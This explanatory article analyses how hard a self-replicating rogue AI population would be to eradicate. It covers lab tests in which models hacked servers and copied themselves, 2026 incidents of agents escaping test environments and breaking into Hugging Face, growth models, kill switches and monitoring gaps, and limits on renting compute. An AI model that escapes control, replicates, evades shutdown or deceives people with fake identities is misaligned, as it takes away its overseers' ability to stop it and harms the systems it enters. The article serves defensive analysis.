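# How hard rogue AI populations would be to eradicate

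## What a rogue AI population needs and what eradication means

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over the internet outside the control of any person or organisation. If such an agent can install itself on more computers and get the money to keep them running, switching off one machine no longer stops it. A copy is one instance of the agent, together with the model, software and computer it depends on. A population is all the copies, running or dormant, that descend from the same escape or release. Eradicating a population means removing every copy in it, so that the search for more can end.

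As of December 2026, nobody has found a self-sustaining population of this kind, so estimates of how hard one would be to remove rest on indirect evidence: laboratory tests in which AI models copied themselves between machines, 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real companies' systems, past police and industry action against human-run cybercrime, and simple mathematical models.

Researchers often call the scenario rogue replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as one or a few agents learning to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and so producing a population that outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authorisation. The paper also points out that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere at once, a difficulty that has little to do with how clever the agents are. A cloud company can close accounts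 on its own service and a court can order seizures in its own country, but a population could spread across many services and countries.

### Rogue agents, chatbots and viruses

A chatbot answers messages and affects the world only through the people who read its answers. An agent is the same kind of model connected to tools that let it run commands, open websites and send messages. It uses the results to choose its next step. In news reports, an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it received, and Veiga (2026) uses this meaning in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. By that standard, an agent that cheats on a test inside its developer's data centre is rogue. Such an agent is easy to remove because the developer owns the machines, holds the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and can stop the program as soon as its staff notice. Removal becomes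 hard when the model itself runs on computers that the developer does not control.

Computer viruses and worms already spread on their own, but most are small programs that follow fixed instructions, and almost any computer can host one. A copy of an AI model is much larger and needs more powerful hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which models broke into servers, installed working copies of a model there and, in some runs, had those copies attack the next server. The largest model copied took up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs, which are specialised chips for running AI. Few machines on the internet have such chips, and a transfer of that size, followed by heavy GPU use, leaves signs that a defender can look for.

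An AI copy is more flexible than a virus. The models in these tests found each server's weakness on their own, moved the files by several different methods and set up each copy differently, so a defender who had learned to recognise one copy might miss the next. However, the test conditions made the task easier. The researchers built the target servers with a single simple flaw and no defensive layers, and gave the models the address. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable GPU servers that the models can both reach and break into.

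### What each copy needs

According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent must reproduce three things on a new machine to fully replicate itself: its weights, its application code and the environment the code runs in. To stay running, the replica also needs the machine, a network connection, money and accounts.

Agents built on the best commercial models lack their own weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, the models could not copy themselves and instead installed Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). A rogue agent that began on a closed model would have to steal its own weights, switch to an open model, or keep buying access. Buying access spares it the cost of a GPU, since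 a small ordinary computer can send the requests, but the seller can cut it off.

Software is the easiest item to obtain. A copy needs a program that runs the model, a second program (the harness) that connects the model to its tools, and a prompt holding its instructions. The open-weight models in these tests used harnesses that are free to download, so defenders would gain little by trying to withhold them.

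Air and colleagues put the rent at $5–8 an hour for the two-GPU machine and $1–2 for the single GPU that ran the smaller models. At those prices, a copy of the larger model costs $120–192 a day, and a thousand copies would cost $120,000–192,000 a day. The smaller models would cost about a fifth to a quarter as much, and they could also run on the best consumer graphics cards. Running copies of either size on stolen machines would avoid the rent.

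A copy that loses its network connection can keep computing, but it can no longer earn money, spread or exchange messages with other copies. The connection also exposes the copy to anyone monitoring its traffic.

A rogue AI population has to earn money as well as spend it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of whether agents could support themselves, describes an agent that earns revenue, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and spends it on computing, storage and transaction fees, while keeping a reserve for weeks when income is low. The agent uses cryptocurrency because it has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account. Some sellers of AI access and a few cloud services already accept cryptocurrency.

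Finally, rogue AIs need accounts, many of which require a name, an email address or a telephone number. Agents can invent fake identities. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created several and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, as Glyn Moody recounts in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Passing a passport check at a cloud company would still be harder than creating a convincing profile on a code-sharing site.

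A copy stops if it loses its computer or its only source of money, but the population can survive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that once an AI replicates, survival depends on the lineage rather than on any single instance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the copies best at earning and hiding would outcompete the rest, so the population would grow harder to remove. That is an inference from how evolution works, and it holds only if copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit. The same work concludes that shutting down servers would become ineffective against reliable replicators. This is an overstatement, because every shutdown removes a copy, and the population shrinks if copies are removed faster than new ones are made.

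### Where copies could live

The most obvious place for a rogue AI to run is a rented machine in the cloud. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an agent that contacts a cloud provider and moves onto hardware its developer does not run. "They can't unplug you," he says in an interview for *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). The developer can't, but the cloud provider can shut the copy down within minutes, and it also has the customer's payment details and activity records. However, it is hard for the provider to tell this customer from the thousands of others who rent GPUs to run AI models, and it may not be keen to look while the bills are paid.

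The owner of a hacked machine can wipe it, but doesn't know that anything is wrong until told. Security companies can supply detection tools, internet providers can cut the connection, and police with a court order can disable the servers an intruder uses to send commands. Some owners act far more slowly than others. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch software and build defences. Most of these organisations' computers could not run a capable model, but they could host a small program that calls one running elsewhere.

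A third possibility is hardware that an intermediary holds on the population's behalf. An agent could pay a person or a shell company to buy machines and keep them running in an office or a flat, and the intermediary might believe the client was an ordinary business. No cloud provider could close the account, and no victim would complain. Only the intermediary, the local police and courts, and perhaps the firms supplying electricity and internet access could shut the machines down or cut them off. If the local government declined to help, foreign defenders may have nobody to ask. No such case has come to light, so this assessment of the difficulty rests on reasoning alone.

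Copies could also sit in storage without running. A dormant copy earns no money but needs almost no resources, and at 119 gigabytes it fits on a cheap portable drive. A storage company can delete the files if it recognises them, but someone would have to physically find a disk kept in a drawer. Such stores form a reservoir, a place from which a cleared population could restart.

### Containment, suppression and eradication

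Success against a rogue AI population can mean containment, suppression or eradication. Containment stops the population from acting or spreading, though some copies may survive. Suppression uses continuous effort to keep the population at a low, tolerated level, as public health services do with diseases they cannot wipe out. The number of copies settles at what epidemiologists call an endemic level when removals balance new copies, and it rises again if the effort slackens. Eradication leaves no copy, running or dormant, and is the only outcome after which defenders can stop.

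*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the first and last of these for AI. It starts from the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper first divides scenarios by which of these two outcomes applies. Governments need plans for carrying out a recovery that is possible but extremely costly. Where recovery is impossible, no response plan helps, so the useful work is to change the conditions beforehand, for instance by building authorisation checks into hardware, so that recovery from the same scenario becomes possible, though still very costly.

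The response to a recoverable incident has two steps in this scheme, and their order matters. Containment comes first and works on the infrastructure that an AI system depends on, of which Gruetzemacher lists five kinds:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the industry that makes the equipment
- power generation and distribution

Gruetzemacher argues that a system operating globally would need all five, while some of them would be enough for survival in one place. Containment can succeed while copies remain, but the second step, threat neutralisation, has to remove every copy before anyone lifts the restrictions. If a government reconnects a network that still has copies on it, the population can start again from roughly where it was. Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure alternative to finding every copy is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, and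 he doubts that any society would accept this short of a near-existential disaster.

The list of five applies to a powerful AI that has displaced people from running the physical world. A population of the kind described here would need less. It would use data centres, networks and power stations that people build and maintain for their own use, so it would not need its own robots or factories. Defenders control everything such a population would depend on, but they also rely on all of it themselves.

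Gruetzemacher puts such a population in a separate category, a swarm of modestly or moderately capable agents spread over cloud services, consumer devices and other equipment. Each agent is unsophisticated, but the swarm is hard to eradicate because its agents are widespread, copy themselves and adapt. He contrasts this with a highly capable system that has just escaped, which for a short time still relies on a few computers that defenders can identify. His framework is conceptual and not based on measurements, but it implies that the chance of eradication depends heavily on how early defenders act, and that measures aimed at data centres will fail against copies that have already moved elsewhere.

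### The threat in late 2026

Agents from several developers went beyond their tests during 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed intrusions by three of its own models. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts such events into four types. Two have happened, namely breaking into someone else's system without authorisation and breaking out of a test environment. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of organisations by AI insiders, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". A self-sustaining population requires more than full escape, because the escaped agent must also find money and machines and keep replacing the copies it loses.

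In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. He worries that within 6–12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hacked computers under common control), with damage possibly in the hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). The word "persistent" matters for eradication because it implies that defenders would fail to clear the machines. Botnets run by people, however, have not always lasted.

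Sceptics object first to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Moody considers talk of agents going rogue an unhelpful anthropomorphism. They are right that the agents were pursuing tasks people had set, and this is relevant to how likely a rogue population is to arise. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% in two years. But the objection matters little once copies are running on machines that nobody controls. An agent still working on a forgotten assignment needs removing as much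 as one with its own aims, and a criminal could release a population on purpose.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the most capable models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He said the fear would seem more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Four months earlier, Air and colleagues had published evidence of self-replication, but for much smaller open-weight models and against easy targets. Thickstun's point about hardware therefore holds for the strongest systems but is weaker for the models that a population could most easily run on.

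A rogue population might also go unnoticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writes that AI companies tightened their test environments quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. No one has seen a self-sustaining population, which is good evidence against a large and disruptive one but weaker evidence against a few dozen copies that pay for their own computing.

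## Population growth against defenders' response time

A few dozen unnoticed copies of a rogue AI could remain a minor nuisance or grow into a population that nobody can clear, depending on how fast they multiply and how fast defenders remove them. Epidemiologists use simple equations to model how an infection spreads while a health service tries to contain it, and these apply to rogue agents with little change. No one has measured the equations' parameters for a real rogue AI population, so the worked examples use assumed values.

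### When a population grows

The replication rate, b, is the number of new copies that each running copy makes per day. The removal rate, d, is the share of running copies that defenders shut down per day. If N is the number of running copies, its daily change is

dN/dt = (b − d)N

While b and d stay constant, N grows or shrinks exponentially. The doubling time is 0.693/(b − d) days, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average (b = 0.1) and defenders remove 5% of copies a day (d = 0.05). The population then doubles every 14 days. If defenders raise removals to 15% a day, the population halves every 14 days.

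The reproduction number, R, is the number of new copies that an average copy makes before defenders remove it. A copy survives 1/d days on average and makes b copies per day, so R = b/d. The population shrinks when R is below 1. In the example, the extra removals cut R from 2 to 0.67. R determines whether a population grows, but not how fast. With b = 2 and d = 1, R is also 2, yet the population doubles in under 17 hours.

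The average survival time, 1/d, is also the defenders' average response time, T, measured from a copy's first activity to its shutdown. So R equals b × T, and defenders win only if T is shorter than the time a copy needs to make another. Because T is a mean, a minority of long-lived copies can raise it a great deal. If defenders remove half the copies after two days and the other half after 60, the mean is 31 days. A population whose copies replicate every ten days would then have an R of about 3, even though half its copies last only two days.

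Defenders can also lower R by preventing new copies from starting, for instance when a cloud company refuses an order or an owner patches a server in time. Suppose each copy would otherwise make five others. If defenders block a share f of them, each copy makes 5 × (1 − f), which falls below 1 only when defenders block more than 80%. For any starting R, the threshold is 1 − 1/R, so it is 50% when R is 2 and 90% when R is 10. Defenders can block a smaller share if they also remove copies faster. If they halve the time each copy survives, it would make 2.5 others instead of five, and blocking slightly more than 60% would be enough.

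Blocking 80% of attempts may not block 80% of copies, because an agent that one provider refuses can easily apply to another. If refusals lead each copy to try twice as often, an 80% block on attempts leaves R at 2. A provider that turns away nearly every rogue customer achieves little if a competitor accepts them all.

The growth equation leaves out the shortage of machines and money that would eventually slow a large population, and the chance events that determine whether the last few copies survive. It is most useful when the population is between these two sizes and defenders are trying to catch up.

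### The cost of a late start

Until someone notices a population, d is close to zero, so almost nothing offsets the new copies. In eight unnoticed days, a population that doubles daily grows by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, while one that doubles monthly grows by a factor of only 1.2. Detection a week sooner could therefore determine whether defenders can eradicate the fast-growing population, but it would hardly change the number of copies they have to remove from the slow-growing one.

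Clean-up also takes longer when defenders start late. If a population grows unhindered at rate b for t days before defenders raise the removal rate d above b, bringing it back to its original size takes t × b/(d − b) days. Delay adds the most time when d is only slightly above b. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.3, each day of delay adds half a day of clean-up. With d = 0.12, each adds five days, so a one-month head start takes five months to undo.

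### Defenders with a fixed capacity

A constant d means that removals rise in step with the population, so that ten times as many copies bring ten times as many removals. That is realistic for an automatic measure, such as a security update that recognises the copies on every machine it reaches. It is too optimistic where each copy needs an investigator and a conversation with a hosting company. Defenders can then remove only a certain number per day, C, however many copies are running, and the equation becomes

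dN/dt = bN − C

If each copy makes b new copies a day and defenders remove C copies a day, new copies and removals balance at a population of N* = C/b. A population below this critical size dies out, and one above it keeps growing. With b = 0.1 and C = 50, N* is 500. A population of 400 at first makes 40 new copies a day and loses 50. The net loss grows as the population shrinks, and defenders remove the last copy after about 16 days. A population of 600 at first makes 60 new copies a day and loses 50. It passes 1,000 after about 16 days and 2,500 after 30, when defenders would need five times their original capacity to hold it steady.

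The critical size also turns a delay into a deadline. For defenders who can remove 50 copies a day, the deadlines are as follows:

| Doubling time with no removals | b | Growth in eight unnoticed days | N* when C = 50 | Time for one copy to reach N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.69 | ×256 | 72 | 6 days |
| 1 week | 0.10 | ×2.2 | 505 | 9 weeks |
| 1 month | 0.023 | ×1.2 | 2,164 | 11 months |

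If the population doubles every day, a team that starts on day eight is already too late. Doubling the team's capacity would double N*, but that gains the team only one day. Halving the growth rate b helps far more, because it doubles N* and also makes each doubling take twice as long. Measures that make new copies slower or more expensive to set up can therefore help more than a larger team of investigators.

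More trained staff raise C roughly in proportion, and so do contacts and authority that defenders arrange in advance. Bulk actions raise it much further, since closing one account that pays for a hundred copies removes all hundred. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives an example of what responders can do inside their own systems. In the first hours of July 20, they disabled 311 file stores that agents had used to exchange messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six of the agents' programs.

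AI tools can speed up the investigation of each case. In an October 2026 post about its internal use of AI, OpenAI reports that a high-speed mode of its coding agent, Codex, cut its engineers' incident investigations from hours to minutes. However, OpenAI was describing its own product, and its engineers already had access to the systems they were examining. The slowest stage still determines C. If analysts can confirm 500 copies a day but hosting companies act on only 50 requests a day, C remains 50. Removals that need a court order take longer. False alarms also use up capacity. If nine in ten suspicious customers are legitimate, a team that can check 500 customers a day removes only 50 copies a day.

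### How fast models have copied themselves

The best measurements of replication speed come from laboratory tests that Air and colleagues ran at Palisade Research and published in May 2026. They made more than 1,000 runs and counted a run as successful if the new copy answered queries. The table gives the results against the same initial target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. In their successful runs, the Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

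| Model | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, which lowered their success rates over all runs to 7% and 15%. Air and colleagues point out that further training can remove refusals from an open-weight model. The figures in the table are therefore a better guide to a population that someone releases on purpose.

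Success rates rose quickly between model generations, from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The hardest part usually came after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs but completed the task in only 19%. Most late failures happened because file transfers timed out or agents ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Better software could prevent some of these failures, and the researchers had not tuned theirs for any of the open-weight models.

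Air and colleagues tested whether copies of a model could go on copying themselves, using four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The model broke into a second machine, installed itself and started the new copy, which then attacked the third. The chain completed three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still able to continue when the researchers stopped the test. In separate tests of later hops with Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of runs succeeded at the second hop and 6% at the third, so long chains would often break at the success rates of the time.

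One new copy every 54 minutes corresponds to a b of about 27 per day. If every copy kept up that pace, a single copy would become more than 60 million within 24 hours. Growth would still be fast if most attempts failed. With one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, b would be about 1.4 per day, and the population would double twice a day.

No real population of these models could keep that up, because the researchers supplied the scarcest resource, servers worth attacking. Every target had a known address, no defences, a suitable GPU, enough disk space and a web application that held the login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The 54 minutes therefore cover the break-in, the file transfer and the installation, but not the search for a target. A copy that rents its machines must instead wait until it has earned enough to pay for a second machine.

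The result is best read as an upper bound on how fast the tested models could spread in practice. The bound does not apply to later models, which may be smaller or better at breaking in. A copy might also attack several servers at once, which the chain did not test. File size also limits how fast a model can spread. Moving the largest model's 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

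Air and colleagues compare their 30–60 minutes per replication with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant's 2024 report. If defenders removed each copy after ten days, the break-even value of b would be 0.1, about 270 times lower than the chain's rate. At the laboratory pace, copies would therefore multiply much faster than defenders removed them. The population would still shrink if a copy needed more than ten days on average to find and take over a suitable server, but no one has measured how long that would take. The time to removal is also uncertain. Ten days is too low for the mean response time because it is a median and covers only detection, but the owner of an expensive GPU may notice a stranger using it sooner.

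### How fast OpenAI responded in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of a developer trying to stop its own agents after they had reached other people's systems. It provides no evidence on replication, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI was hosting and did not install copies of themselves elsewhere. It does provide dates for each stage of the response, which OpenAI published in its technical report:

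| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI investigates an outage, rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
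| July 20 | OpenAI takes its first containment measures and links its agents to the intrusion |
| July 23 | Staff report that everything running on the models concerned has shut down |
| July 29 | Staff find and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the same family of models |

Detection took up most of the response time. Almost eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's alert, and staff then needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During those hours, the agents were still extending their access and read 956 stored secrets. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from a single program to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

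Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the June 27 alert and an internal team's discovery, a month earlier, of agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face, which used AI in its own defence, had gone public three days before OpenAI's alert. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them.

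The first shutdowns came nearly 12 days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8. In that time, a population that doubled daily would have grown about 3,400-fold, and one that doubled monthly would have grown by a third. A population facing a response that slow would shrink only if it made fewer than one new copy per running copy every 12 days.

Eradication depends as much on how quickly defenders finish as on how quickly they start. OpenAI owned the machines, held the weights and had the activity records, yet it took four days after the alert to report that the models were shut down. Six days later it found another checkpoint, which had gone unnoticed because it handled little traffic. A rogue population would have similar low-traffic copies on machines the defenders don't own.

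Agents also regained access that earlier agents had obtained and stopped using. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. The earlier agents had first obtained that access six days before. The leftover files stayed usable without any agent running, so shutting down every agent or deleting the model the earlier agents ran on would not have removed them. Two weeks earlier, agents had similarly found a new route to the internet within two days of OpenAI bringing the rebuilt system online.

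A prepared developer could do better in some respects than OpenAI did in this incident. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and its most thorough monitoring did not yet cover this kind of work. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team to the agents' activity more than a day before the break-in, about nine days earlier than the real alert. That claim is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI made the comparison after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

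### Emergency shutdown systems

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter response times. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas on June 27 staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

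OpenAI monitors its models in layers because checking everything closely would take too many resources. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, then an AI reviewer, then more thorough automated investigations, and then a human response. The August post says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

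In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service is back, so an agent would gain nothing by attacking it.

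OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, describes the switch as part of a wider set of safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report on the post, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or system has decided to intervene, and an automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision. Where people decide, the two 30-minute periods allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause.

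In September, a month after OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule, Stan (2026) reported on a real case in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The agent had reached the internet from a training environment. Two and a half hours is much better than 12 days, but it would have been enough for almost three hops at the pace of the Palisade chain.

A fast kill switch doesn't help if the monitoring misses the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* cites a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every run and missed 20 in every run. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the monitoring would probably catch a careless agent more often, but an agent that can survive on its own is unlikely to be careless. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown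 fully automatic in severe cases, which would save time, but false alarms would then interrupt research.

Other companies sell similar controls to businesses that use agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that lets an operator halt one session, one agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs. That could stop an agent that depends on those accounts, even if it resists.

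All these systems work because the operator controls the machines that run the model or the accounts that the agent uses. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, and the company handles its public services separately. A copy that runs an open-weight model on a rented or stolen server doesn't go through the developer's software, so the developer cannot turn it off. Whoever owns or rents out that server has to find the copy and shut it down.

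## Denying compute through cloud, GPU rental and chip controls

A copy that runs its own model needs a GPU for as long as it runs. The company that rents out GPUs can refuse the order or switch the machine off, and governments can decide who may rent or own them. Controls on compute (computing power) appeal to policymakers because AI chips are expensive, few firms make them and a rogue population can't build its own. These controls work less well against a population that needs only a few chips and can choose among many sellers.

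### What a provider can see

Suppose an agent has $500 in cryptocurrency and wants to run another copy of itself on a rented two-GPU machine. At $5–8 an hour, the money lasts about three to four days, so the new copy has to start earning quickly. Nobody has documented a rogue agent renting a machine this way, but an agent that tried would have to go through the same steps as any other customer.

At sign-up, the provider sees an email address, often a phone number, and the customer's IP address. Large clouds usually give new accounts little or no GPU allowance and make customers apply for more, so an employee or an automated check reviews the account before it gets a powerful machine. Many smaller GPU clouds skip this step.

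A card payment gives the provider a name, a bank and a country to compare with the sign-up details, while a cryptocurrency payment may show only a wallet address. Customers who pay in advance may also face less scrutiny, because providers check new customers partly to avoid unpaid bills.

Once a rented machine is running, the provider can see how heavily the GPUs are being used, how much data goes in and out, and which addresses the machine contacts. The provider doesn't normally look inside a customer's machine, and some machines encrypt their memory to prevent this. A copy that only runs its model is hard to tell from a small company with a chatbot. A copy that scans the internet for servers to break into is easier to spot, because few legitimate customers contact thousands of unfamiliar addresses.

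A provider often learns of a problem only when a victim complains. The victim looks up the attacking IP address in a public register, finds the provider's abuse contact and sends records of the attack. The provider then matches the address and time to a customer. If that customer is a reseller, the provider has to pass the complaint on and wait. An AI copy that earns its money from ordinary freelance work and attacks nobody may never prompt a complaint.

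When a provider suspends a rogue population's account, it can save the disks and connection records before deleting anything, since they may lead to other copies. If the population keeps its weights elsewhere and has a second account, another copy can rent replacement compute the same day. Spreading copies over many accounts protects the population from losing them all at once, but the agents have to pass sign-up and payment checks for each account.

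### Agents that call a developer's model

An agent that buys access to a closed model is much more exposed. The developer receives every request and produces every reply, so it can see what the agent is trying to do, which a company renting out GPUs usually can't. It can also block the same behaviour across all its customers at once. Even if copies of the agent's program run on a thousand cheap computers in 50 countries, they all stop working when the developer refuses their requests.

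An agent can delay being cut off by using stolen accounts, so that its requests appear to come from real customers, or by going through a reseller that mixes many users' requests together. It can also switch to an open-weight model, which dozens of companies run on their own GPUs and sell access to. Each company can cut off an agent it recognises, but it can't make the others do the same. If every seller refuses, the agent can still run a model itself. Central shutdown is therefore very effective against a population that depends on one closed model, but it also gives that population a strong reason to move to other models.

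### How concentrated the market is

Three companies dominate cloud computing. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% barely changed from a year earlier, although Google gained three points and Amazon lost three. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Another dozen firms had around 1% each. That leaves roughly a tenth of the market, or about $17 billion a quarter, to smaller companies.

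These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary servers. GPU rental is probably less concentrated, because newer companies known as neoclouds specialise in it. Their revenue passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, triple the figure a year earlier, according to Synergy figures in FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon's cloud dominance as neoclouds rise*. The largest, CoreWeave, went from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in the two years to late 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2% share in the third quarter of 2026 implies quarterly revenue of around $3 billion.

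Peer-to-peer marketplaces are smaller still, and none is among the firms that Synergy lists at 1% or more. On Vast.ai, the owner of a single machine can rent it to a stranger. Vast.ai can ban a customer, but it doesn't control the hardware. Akash, another marketplace, records rental agreements on a blockchain, and no central company approves each customer.

A rogue population would be tiny compared with any of these markets. Running a thousand copies of the larger model in the Palisade tests on rented machines would cost $11–17 million a quarter, at most about 0.01% of world cloud spending. A provider with only 0.1% of the market takes in about ten times that. If the three largest clouds refused every rogue customer, they would close off most of the world's cloud capacity, but the other providers would still have far more than the population needs. The refusals would constrain only a population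 too large for those other providers to supply.

Refusals still slow a population down. Suppose a copy with enough money can find a machine for the next copy in one day, and refusals and longer checks increase this to five days. The replication rate b then falls from 1 to 0.2 per day, and defenders can keep R below 1 by removing the average copy within five days instead of one. This extra time may be the most useful thing cloud controls can provide, and it doesn't require any provider to catch every copy.

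### Identity rules for cloud customers

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies check who their foreign customers are. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the proposal three years later as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, US providers and their foreign resellers would need written programmes to collect, verify and keep identifying information about foreign customers. They would also have to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Another aim of the proposal is to let the department prohibit or restrict access to US cloud services, according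 to the National Law Review.

The rule remains unfinished almost six years after the order. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have followed.

If the rule took effect, the identity checks would give investigators a name to compare across accounts and would make each new account slower to open. The reports on AI training would not help, because a copy runs a model that is already trained. The rule would also miss copies that pass as American customers and copies that rent from foreign companies with no link to a US provider.

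The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal would be ineffective, put customers' privacy at risk and make US clouds less competitive. The last objection also matters for defence, because if honest customers moved abroad to avoid the checks, US providers and courts could reach less of the market. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the identity checks in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, calling them an important step despite their limits. However, they wanted the department to delay the monitoring of AI models until allied countries had agreed to similar rules.

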